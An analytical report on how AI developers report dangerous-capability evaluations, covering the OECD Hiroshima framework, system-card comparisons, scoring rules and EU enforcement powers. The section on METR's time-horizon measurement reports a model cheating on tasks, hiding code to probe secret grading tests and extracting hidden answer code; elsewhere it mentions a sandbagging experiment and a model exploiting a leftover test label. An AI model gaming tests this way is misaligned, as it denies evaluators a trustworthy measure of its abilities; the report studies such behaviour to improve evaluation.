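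Bogen and colleagues conclude that this freedom limits comparability, but also defend it. The respondents included cloud companies, telephone operators and three businesses with fewer than ten employees, and a uniform format could have produced irrelevant or misleading answers from some of them. The OECD's list of submissions also includes a preparatory school in Korea. A field for scores on a biological weapons test would have been relevant to only a handful of these organizations.

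Companies may also value the exercise for reasons unrelated to comparison. Participants reported several internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Bogen and colleagues suggest that, at companies with mature procedures, the questionnaire can prompt different teams to coordinate.

Some participants may not want closer comparison. Bogen and colleagues describe a University of Tokyo study that drew on interviews with 11 participating organizations. The study proposed scoring or ranking the reports and recorded objections to that idea. Because the answers vary so much in scope, a ranking would have rewarded companies partly for how they interpreted the questions.

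### More boxes in 2026

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new version is simpler and more structured. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organizations that put AI systems into use), which should remove some of the confusion about whose point of view to take. More than 50 organizations had pledged to complete it.

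The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* replaces much of the free text on testing with tick boxes. One question lists 17 practices for finding and evaluating risks, including internal red-teaming, public benchmarks, internal benchmarks and elicitation. Readers can now count how many developers claim to use outside red-teamers without reading through prose answers.

Readers can learn little from the boxes about how a company carries out each practice. If Developers A and B had each built their own version of LabFix, both could tick "internal benchmarks" even though their tools and numbers of attempts differed.

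Version 2.0 also defines a few terms. It defines red-teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture", which describes a simulated break-in at a company better than it describes a biologist trying to get weapons advice out of a chatbot.

The new questions on decisions are more promising. Companies have to explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable". They also describe who can approve a release, what evidence that person needs, and what limits apply to the test results. Readers need these facts, among others, to understand how a score led to a decision. But a company without formal thresholds may describe its general policies instead, and companies are not asked for the value of any threshold.

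The sections on risk and public reporting still have no field for scores. Companies can name the metrics they use and tick a box to show that they publish summaries of evaluation results, with links. Microsoft took part in the OECD-led task force that developed this version, according to IT Brief Australia. The company has also argued that consistent measurement remains a major gap.

By the end of November 2026, the OECD's list had 35 new reports, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian developer Cohere. Sixteen of the 25 first-round organizations appear to have filed again, if an unnamed American entry is Google's. Google's 2025 entry also lacks its name. Amazon and Mistral AI had pledged to report, but neither was among the new submissions. The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September but does not appear to have published that analysis yet.

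### Volunteers writing about whole companies

The four answers to question 1c are good evidence that asking companies the same question is not enough to make their answers comparable. These companies had the staff and experience to answer in full, and some had helped to develop the framework, but they described different activities and gave figures that measured different things. Of the four levels of standardization, the questionnaire fixed headings and fields but left definitions and procedures to the companies.

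The case is much weaker evidence about templates for single evaluations, such as STREAM's, because the framework mainly covers a whole organization, which may test dozens of models and products in a year. One score would not have answered a question about the organization's general approach, so a company that left out a score was not necessarily hiding it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many scores in their system cards. A question about one named model, with fields for the version, the number of attempts and the threshold, might have produced far more comparable answers from the same four companies.

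The framework is voluntary, so it cannot show how developers would respond to compulsory questions. Meta and xAI did not file reports in the first round, and the companies that did may have been those most comfortable with public disclosure.

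## How completely developers report the same details

The Hiroshima framework's questions covered whole companies, so the answers can't show how fully a developer describes a single test. Readers can judge that from reports on individual models. The largest developers all test whether their models can help with biological weapons, sometimes with the same questions, so readers can check whether each report gives the same basic facts about those tests.

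### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of this kind by applying STREAM's criteria to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They considered only companies that had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks, and took one public report from each. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about these tests to grade. The sample therefore shows near-best rather than typical reporting in early 2025.

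Reed and colleagues graded most tests twice before a joint review, but only one of them initially graded the Gemini report because time was short. The companies' safety teams could object before the grades became final. This step probably caught some details the graders had missed, but a company had little reason to point out credit it did not deserve.

The researchers counted 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to one another. At least one report met 16 of the 23 at least partly, and at least one met eight in full. No report met even the minimum for the other seven. These figures take the best example of each criterion from anywhere in the three reports. Single tests did much worse:

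| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long written questions about biological threats | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Its best-reported test, on laboratory biology | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, on virology and hazardous knowledge | 5 of 19 | 26% |

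The totals vary because some criteria don't apply to every test. The scores for OpenAI's two tests differ by about 19 percentage points, so a single grade for each company would hide large differences between tests.

Developers also left out different details. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all reported results for a version of the same virology test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human score, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

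The missing human scores made Google's results hard to interpret. Its report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that the new model was somewhat better but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

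A reader can fill that kind of gap only if the benchmark is public. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example, so outside readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, and they had no published paper to check.

The seven criteria that no report met included sample questions, detailed descriptions of elicitation, and concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may not have thought of these items, or may have worried that including them would help attackers or competitors.

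All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so the study is a useful baseline but cannot show whether the standard changed anything. Three reports on one kind of risk also can't represent the whole industry. The researchers had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, but they did not measure this.

### Scores published since then

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on reports from 2026. The later scoring projects cover more companies but ask broader questions.

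The best known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because they revised many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But companies in both editions also lost points: Anthropic lost 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Some companies had stopped disclosing facts that they used to publish.

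Most of the Index covers other matters, such as training data, computing power and how people use the models. On evaluations, Wan and colleagues found that developers reported a wide range of tests but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. These findings agree with the earlier comparison but don't update it much, because the Index covered the same generation of models as Reed and colleagues. It scored OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude 4 and Google on Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

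The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, sets out what each company reported about its tests in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, records that Anthropic ran its final tests on the version it released and did not test for chemical risks. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming. This rates the quality of the testing, which could be high even if a developer reported little about it.

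*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades company policies, so a high grade shows only what a company has promised. One company received 75% for its commitments to share evaluation results.

Reports have become long, but a long report can still leave out the number of runs. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect 'em all?*. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Some cards included dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful.

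### Eight fields in two reports from late 2026

The table below covers eight details that a reader needs to interpret a biological test, and is based on a reading of the documents, not a published score. The OpenAI columns come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September. The Anthropic column covers one exercise from its card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, and relies on the passages that Mowshowitz quotes. "Not quoted" means that the detail is missing from those passages, though it may be in the card.

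| Field | OpenAI: four tests of laboratory skill | OpenAI: four tests of biological design | Anthropic: exercise with expert teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 322, 108, 60 and 156 questions | Describes each dataset; exact number of test items for only one | Two scenarios with 16 participants each |
| Version tested | "Astra"; no checkpoint named | Astra, with separate scores for a "helpful-only" version on three tests | Mythos 5.2; checkpoint not quoted |
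| Safeguards active | Refusal training; scores given with and without an adjustment for refusals | Helpful-only version, meant to answer requests that Astra refuses | Not quoted |
| Elicitation | One general statement about prompting and supporting software | The same statement, plus the tools available on two tests | People worked with the model on a 16-hour task |
| Number of runs | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not quoted |
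| Uncertainty | Not in the text | Not in the text | Not quoted |
| Human baseline | Expert scores for all four; number of experts for three | No human scores | Graders' estimate of the time needed without the model |
| Score for ruling the ability out | 31%, 54%, 80% and 36.4% | A threshold for each test, on its own scale | None quoted |

OpenAI's first column is the most complete. For its protocol test, the card states that 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took part, and that the 54% threshold is the 80th-percentile expert score. It does not state how long they had or what they could look up, although STREAM also asks for both.

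The information on refusals changes one result. Astra scored 63.33% on a test of tacit knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. The adjusted score is a deliberate upper limit, since the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong. With the adjustment, Astra passed three of the four thresholds instead of two, and OpenAI treated it as having High capability as a precaution.

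The missing number of runs is less serious, but without it readers can't tell how OpenAI calculated its virology score. Each answer on the test earns either full credit or none, so a single pass through the 322 questions could produce 179 right answers (55.59%) or 180 (55.90%), but not the 55.78% that OpenAI reports. The company must have averaged several passes or excluded some questions.

Uncertainty matters most on the protocol test, the only one of the four on which Astra stayed below the threshold. Astra's adjusted score was 45.37% on 108 questions. If those questions are a random sample of all the questions OpenAI could have asked, a 95% interval extends about 9 points on either side of the score, to nearly 55%, just above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain because it comes from only 19 people. OpenAI's conclusion about Astra did not depend on this test, but a conclusion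 about another model might.

OpenAI does report these details elsewhere in the same card, for an experiment on whether Astra could deliberately hide its abilities on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. It gives the number of questions (400), the number of samples per question (three) and 95% confidence intervals.

Reporting differs for the four design tests, which cover skills that might help an expert create a new threat, such as predicting how a change to a protein will affect its function. OpenAI sets a threshold for each test but calls it preliminary. For three of them, it drew on a survey of 14 outside experts, who helped decide what score would be worrying but did not take the tests themselves. Readers therefore learn the thresholds but not how well a person would score.

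The card also contains information that few templates would request. OpenAI reported two older design tests for a final time and explained why it was dropping them. In one, early versions of the model could use a label left in the test software to work out how many right answers there were. This is some evidence that developers may report more than a list requires, though OpenAI was free to choose its own list.

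Google and Meta have no columns because their evidence is harder to assign to one new model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the earlier Gemini 3 Pro card for known limitations and the approach to evaluating content safety. Google described severe risks from Gemini 3 Pro in a separate document, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Readers have to combine these documents and decide which statements still apply. STREAM has graders look at only one document, so it would penalize this arrangement even if the documents together were complete.

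Meta now publishes separate safety reports. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and concludes that the remaining risks of using the model in Meta's own assistant were acceptable. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* followed for a later version. But when Meta released a more capable family in October, it promised in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) that a full report with additional safety evaluations would be available "soon". Completeness therefore depends partly on when someone looks, since even a complete report comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on the first day if it arrives a month after release.

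### Where reporting has and has not converged

On this evidence, OpenAI's reporting has become more complete in at least one important respect, but developers have not clearly converged on reporting the same details.

The clearest change is in thresholds, where OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have moved in opposite directions. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that Anthropic already published thresholds for individual tests, while OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally. They encouraged OpenAI to share these more publicly. By September 2026, OpenAI's card gave an indicative threshold for every biological test. Anthropic had meanwhile adopted a new safety policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy puts less emphasis on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The Future of Life Institute's summer index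 urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

Anthropic has a reason for the change, since a quiz can't show whether a model has reached the company's second threshold, CB-2. According to Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, that threshold concerns whether a model can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out how much the company's case depends on tests that require a lot of human work.

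In the November exercise, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of the 16 in the other thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These results are informative, but they fit poorly into fields designed for benchmarks, where "number of items" could mean two scenarios or 32 participants.

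OpenAI's card also gives item counts and expert scores for all four tests of laboratory skill. Reed and colleagues had listed reporting both among the easiest improvements developers could make. Judging whether this is now normal practice would require the same facts about the newest Google and Meta models.

Other gaps from 2025 remain. The text of OpenAI's biology section still doesn't include a complete sample question with its answer, and it describes elicitation on the laboratory tests only in general terms. It partly states what would change OpenAI's assessment. It gives the thresholds and mentions that further laboratory studies might alter the High rating, but it doesn't specify how many of the four design tests a model would have to pass before OpenAI considered it Critical.

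None of these comparisons can detect a test that a developer ran and never mentioned. A report could give all eight details for four tests and omit a fifth that went badly. *Evaluation Cards* includes this "file-drawer" problem in its proposed questions for evaluators, along with whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results.

### Template, law or imitation

STREAM recommends publishing thresholds, and may have influenced OpenAI to publish its own. Reed and colleagues sent their grades to OpenAI's safety team, so the company had probably seen the recommendation. But OpenAI already had the thresholds and could have decided to publish them for its own reasons.

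There is better evidence that asking companies a fixed list of questions can draw out new information. For the second edition of the Transparency Index, in 2024, researchers kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to submit reports covering them. Their average score rose from 37 to 58. Companies in both editions published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounted for much of the improvement. The effect may depend on people continuing to ask and companies continuing to answer. In 2025, several companies did not submit reports, and the researchers had to compile the information on six of them themselves. The score for one of the six, Mistral, fell by 37 points.

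Laws may explain why some developers publish these documents. Anthropic's 2026 cards refer to a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as the company's own safety policy, which suggests that legal duties now shape the assessments. Campsie and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, and California's law took effect that year. But that law requires only summaries of results, so it would not explain why a developer began reporting the number of questions or the experts' scores.

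The EU Code requires much more detail, but mainly in confidential documents. Those documents may have become more alike while the public reports stayed different. Wan and colleagues found that the Code's signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on public transparency. But most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies, and the Index scored models like o3 and Claude 4 that came out before the Code was final. Companies that were already more open may simply have been more willing to sign.

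Developers also copy one another and share tests. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 as describing the virology test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Such sharing would make reports look more alike even if no developer had read STREAM or worried about a regulator. In the 2025 Index, Anthropic disclosed enough on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on others. Imitation could produce that pattern, but so could similar customers, similar lawyers or the same outside testers.

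To separate these explanations, researchers would need to grade every major report from early 2025 onwards with the same criteria, including the sections on cybersecurity. STREAM covers only chemical and biological tests, whereas the laws cover cyberattacks as well. If the law was the main cause, both sections should have improved by about the same amount. Suppose the average biology test went from meeting 9 criteria to meeting 14, and the average cyber test went from 9 to 12. The extra improvement in biology would be

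(14 − 9) − (12 − 9) = 2 criteria,

which is the most that one could tentatively credit to STREAM. Even that could be an underestimate, if a company liked the checklist and used it for its cyber tests too, or an overestimate, if biology improved for some unrelated reason.

If one developer began to publish refusal-adjusted scores and others followed over the next few releases, without any new rule or template, the most likely explanation would be that the others copied the first. Comparing Meta, which has not signed the EU Code, with companies that have signed it would give some indication of the Code's effect. But there are only a few large developers, and STREAM, the Code and California's law all appeared within about six months of one another, so it may never be possible to tell from statistics alone why reporting changed.

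Direct evidence would be more convincing. Developers could state in each report which template they used, and researchers could interview the staff who wrote the report or compare early drafts with the published text. An outside evaluator that writes many reports could run a small experiment by giving the STREAM template to a random half of its writers and having other people grade the reports without knowing who used it.

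## When the same field holds different measurements

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models o3 and o1 each scored 59% on a set of virology questions. SecureBio, which had written the questions, tested the same two models and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. In a template, both pairs of figures could go in a field called "Virology Capabilities Test score". Someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would think the newer model, o3, was no better than o1 at this work, while someone who saw only SecureBio's would think it was clearly better.

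### One virology test, two answer formats

The Virology Capabilities Test measures practical laboratory skill. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. After other experts reviewed the questions and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, 322 remained.

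OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* describes an early set of 350 questions in a "single select" format, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio's recommended format requires the model to pick every correct answer.

Suppose a question about a failed virus culture comes with five statements, two of which are correct. A model that knows the obvious cause but not the subtle one gets full credit in the single-answer format and none in the other. The multiple-answer format also magnifies small differences. If one model judges each of the five statements correctly 85% of the time and another 81% of the time, and the judgements are independent, their chances of getting all five right are

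0.85⁵ ≈ 44% and 0.81⁵ ≈ 35%.

These inputs are chosen to match the real scores, but they show how a gap of four points per statement can become a gap of nine points per question.

Reed and colleagues suggest that o3 and o1 may have tied because the easier format was saturated, meaning that better models could no longer score higher on it. A test can saturate well below 100% if the remaining questions have disputed answers, and SecureBio found a few on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. Chance could also have hidden a modest improvement, since with 350 questions the standard error of the difference between two independent scores near 59% is about 3.7 points.

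The change in questions matters less. If SecureBio had simply removed 28 of OpenAI's 350 questions, and o3 had answered all 28 correctly, its score on the rest would have been about 55%. In that case, most of the fall to 44% must have come from the format or other differences in how the two organizations ran the test.

OpenAI disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card came out. But OpenAI didn't say how the format might affect the result. In the same card, it gave a better account of the format of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI explained that it had replaced multiple choice with short written answers, that this made the test harder and more realistic, and that scientists had taken the new version to provide a human score.

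### Human scores from the wrong version

Human baselines are also measured in a particular answer format. In the o3 card, OpenAI gave an average human score of 40%, presumably for the single-answer format. SecureBio's virologists averaged 22.1% in the multiple-answer format. The table shows each model's lead over each baseline, in percentage points.

| Model score | Against the 40% baseline | Against the 22.1% baseline |
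|---|---|---|
| o3, single answer: 59% | +19 | +37 |
| o3, multiple answers: 44% | +4 | +22 |
| o1, single answer: 59% | +19 | +37 |
| o1, multiple answers: 35% | −5 | +13 |

Both models beat the experts by 13 to 22 points when the formats match. Using the wrong baseline could make o1 appear to trail the experts or to lead them by 37 points.

Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the virology test, the expert score came from the multiple-answer format, while Google's result came from the single-answer one, as they noted under the chart. Their conclusion that Gemini beat the experts holds up, because SecureBio measured Gemini at 37.6% in the multiple-answer format, which is harder. But the chart exaggerates Gemini's lead.

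OpenAI's human baseline for the test has also changed. The card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, again describes 350 questions but gives a human score of 22.1% instead of 40%. It labels the test "MCQ", for multiple-choice questions, which could mean either format. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), about a model for biology research, called the test "multi-select". Anyone plotting OpenAI's virology results from 2025 to 2026 would need to know when the format changed, and the April card doesn't make that clear.

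"Expert score" can mean different things even within one system card. On a test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI reported a "consensus" expert score of 80% and an 80th-percentile expert score of 63%. All the o3 and o4-mini models it tested scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%. If a template had only one box for the human baseline, the developer could describe the same results as "below expert level" or "above most experts" by choosing which score to enter.

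SecureBio's virologists answered only questions in their own specialities, while the models answered all of them. To partly correct for this, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. This figure is easier to interpret than the gap between o3's 43.8% and the virologists' 22.1%, because each comparison used the same questions.

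### Three ways to score a cheat

METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
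|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

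Each rule has some justification. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model did not do the assigned task, but it may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model for finding the exploit, which is a real skill, though not the one METR wanted to measure. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, even though this rule seems neutral.

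How Sol compares with other models depends on whether cheating counts as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that under the standard rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating does count, Sol's time horizon is about 24 times as long.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A template with a time-horizon field would probably contain "11.3 hours", the result of METR's usual method, and omit the most important finding, that the method had stopped working well for this model.

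Refusals raise the same problem. Developer A counted its model's refusals as wrong when it calculated its 51% on LabFix. The score would be 68% if refusals were left out, and 76% if they counted as right. Only the 51% is below the 60% threshold. All three rules are in use. OpenAI has published scores that count refusals as successes, and SecureBio often leaves refusals out.

The rule for scoring refusals can change a ranking, as it did when SecureBio compared a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with earlier models that refused many of the questions. Some refusals are also hard to classify. On one test, GPT-5.5's responses sometimes began with a refusal but then included much of the answer.

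### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models have to work out without instructions. It measures general ability to learn rather than dangerous capabilities, but it is an unusually clear example because one organization tested the same model in two ways. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the model.

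The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
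|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two best scores come from different rows, so they differ in reasoning effort as well as harness. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points instead of 37.2. The correction is small, but readers need to know the effort setting to make it. Effort greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but has little effect in the other.

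News reports soon made the mistake of comparing scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. On the Standard harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra was about 55 points, rather than the 92 points implied by comparing across harnesses.

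The human score for this benchmark is also ambiguous. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, but scores also depend on how few moves a player needs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% is between these two figures, although it comes from a different set of games. A template's choice of baseline would therefore determine whether Astra counts as better or worse than human.

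### Risk labels that share a place but not a scale

Most reports on frontier models end with a label for the level of danger, and a template could easily include a field for it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI would enter "High" for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry. Anthropic would enter "CB-1" or "CB-2" for chemical and biological weapons, and Google would state whether a model had reached a "critical capability level".

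These labels are ranked within each company but share no common scale. OpenAI's High level in biology concerns meaningful help for novices who want to create known biological threats. Anthropic's CB-1 also concerns known weapons, but each company uses its own tests and judgement to decide when a model has reached the level. The companies also use the word "critical" differently, as their answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire showed. Sorting the labels from low to high in a single column would imply a ranking that none of the companies has made.

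A label can also reflect caution more than measurement. OpenAI often writes that it is "treating" a model as High, which can mean it could not rule the level out. Readers also can't tell from the label what protections are in place. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 High in biology, but it trained Rosalind not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and did not use automatic monitors to block unsafe answers as they appeared, because it offered the model only to approved organizations.

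### What disclosure can repair

These cases suggest a short list of fields that a reader needs before treating a difference between two scores as meaningful. Some of these fields would let the reader correct the comparison, and others would only show that the scores cannot be compared.

| Source of the difference | What the report should state | What a reader could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | How many there were, and how many of the other answers were right | Recalculate the score under any of the three rules |
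| Human baseline | Format, question set, participants, and whether the figure is an average, a percentile or a consensus | Find a baseline that matches the model's test, if there is one |
| Answer format | Whether the model had to find one correct answer or all of them | Avoid comparing scores across formats |
| Harness | What the model could remember, its tools, and its effort and spending limits | Compare only models tested under the same conditions |
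| Cheating | The definition, the number of cases on each task, and the result under each rule | See how far the conclusion depends on the rule |
| Risk label | The definition, and whether the developer measured the level or assumed it | Compare the definitions |

Differences in how developers score refusals are the easiest to fix. If Developers A and B both published their refusal counts, a reader could quickly recalculate both LabFix scores using the same rule, though B's five attempts per question would still make the scores hard to compare.

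Disclosure does not make it possible to convert a score from one answer format to another. On the virology test, o3 and o1 both scored 59% in OpenAI's single-answer format, but 44% and 35% respectively in SecureBio's format. No formula could produce both of those scores from the single-answer score alone. Publishing every answer would not help either, because the models chose only one option per question. Getting the other scores required running the test again, as SecureBio did.

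The same is true of harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, but with the Provider Adapter it did slightly worse with no effort than with low effort. A reader who knew only the Standard scores could not have predicted which effort setting would do better with the Provider Adapter.

METR described its rules and gave Sol's result under each, which is about as much as a report can do. More detail or a recalculation would not show what Sol could achieve without cheating. To measure that, METR would need tasks that are harder to cheat on, or instructions that lead the model to cheat less. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

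Comparisons between companies are therefore most reliable when one evaluator runs the same procedure on every model. SecureBio's scores of 43.8% for o3, 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet all come from the same questions in the same format. The models' safeguards also have to be comparable. SecureBio ran the same test on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to see which harmful biology requests they refused, but only the GPT-5.4 results included the external content filters. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful requests, and SecureBio concluded that this did not clearly show how the model would behave once released.

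A shared procedure also does not guarantee a good measurement. METR had counted successful cheating as failure since at least its 2025 test of o3, but its 11.3-hour figure for Sol was still not robust.

### When a tailored test is better evidence

OpenAI has argued against relying on uniform procedures. In July 2026 it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of a game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. As a result, Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. With two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concluded that people comparing models should use the settings that best match real use.

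The argument is strong for dangerous capability evaluations. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use the product as it is sold, with its memory and tools. A harness that weakens one company's models could make them look safe when they are not. A uniform test can also be a poor one. OpenAI's written version of ProtocolQA departed from the standard format, which probably made it better evidence. Campsie and colleagues similarly point out that companies often introduce tests no other company uses because the common ones no longer capture the abilities or risks they care about.

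However, the company that tailors a test also has an interest in the result. OpenAI benefits from a high score on ARC-AGI-3, so it had a strong incentive to look for settings that were holding its model back. On a test of weapons knowledge, a low score may let a developer avoid extra safeguards or a delayed release, and outsiders would not know if it had searched less thoroughly for such settings. Tailoring deserves more trust when it raises a score the developer would rather keep low.

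Whether a tailored or a uniform test is better depends on the question. Testers who want to know whether a model could give dangerous help need the conditions that bring out its best performance, even if no other model has been tested that way. Comparing the capabilities of different companies' models requires matching conditions, or at least an equal effort to get the best from each. ARC Prize reached much the same view and decided to publish both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the two harnesses.

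Developers could do the same with their tests of dangerous abilities. Developer B could report one LabFix score from a single attempt without tools, and another from five attempts with a literature search. The first would be comparable with a score that A obtained in the same way, provided both counted refusals alike. The second would show what a determined user might get from the model. The template would need two fields instead of one, and developers would have to agree on how to run the simpler test.

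## Who reads and checks a completed report

Even if developers agreed on a simpler way to run LabFix, they would still be reporting on their own work. The ARRIVE trial suggested that a checklist achieves little if nobody checks it. This lends some support to the stronger claim that uniform reports become informative only when someone with power over the developer checks them. In the EU, the AI Office has had that power since 2 August 2026.

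### What the AI Office can demand

The tick boxes on the Model Documentation Form show who is entitled to each item, but they don't help a reader who receives a poor answer. The AI Act gives the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, a series of increasingly strong powers to deal with such answers.

The mildest is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, officials can ask for the documentation a provider must keep, plus anything else they need to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. Officials could therefore ask Developer A how many LabFix questions its model refused, even if A's report never mentioned refusals.

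If the answers are insufficient, or officials want to investigate a systemic risk, they can test the model themselves or appoint independent experts to do it, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows their access to include the model's weights (its learned parameters), the computers that run it, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logs that would record what the testers did. Testers could then run LabFix on a version of A's model that does not refuse and check whether it still scored 51%.

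When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward because the organizations with the most experience with these tests often work with developers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can then require a company to comply with its documentation duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act.

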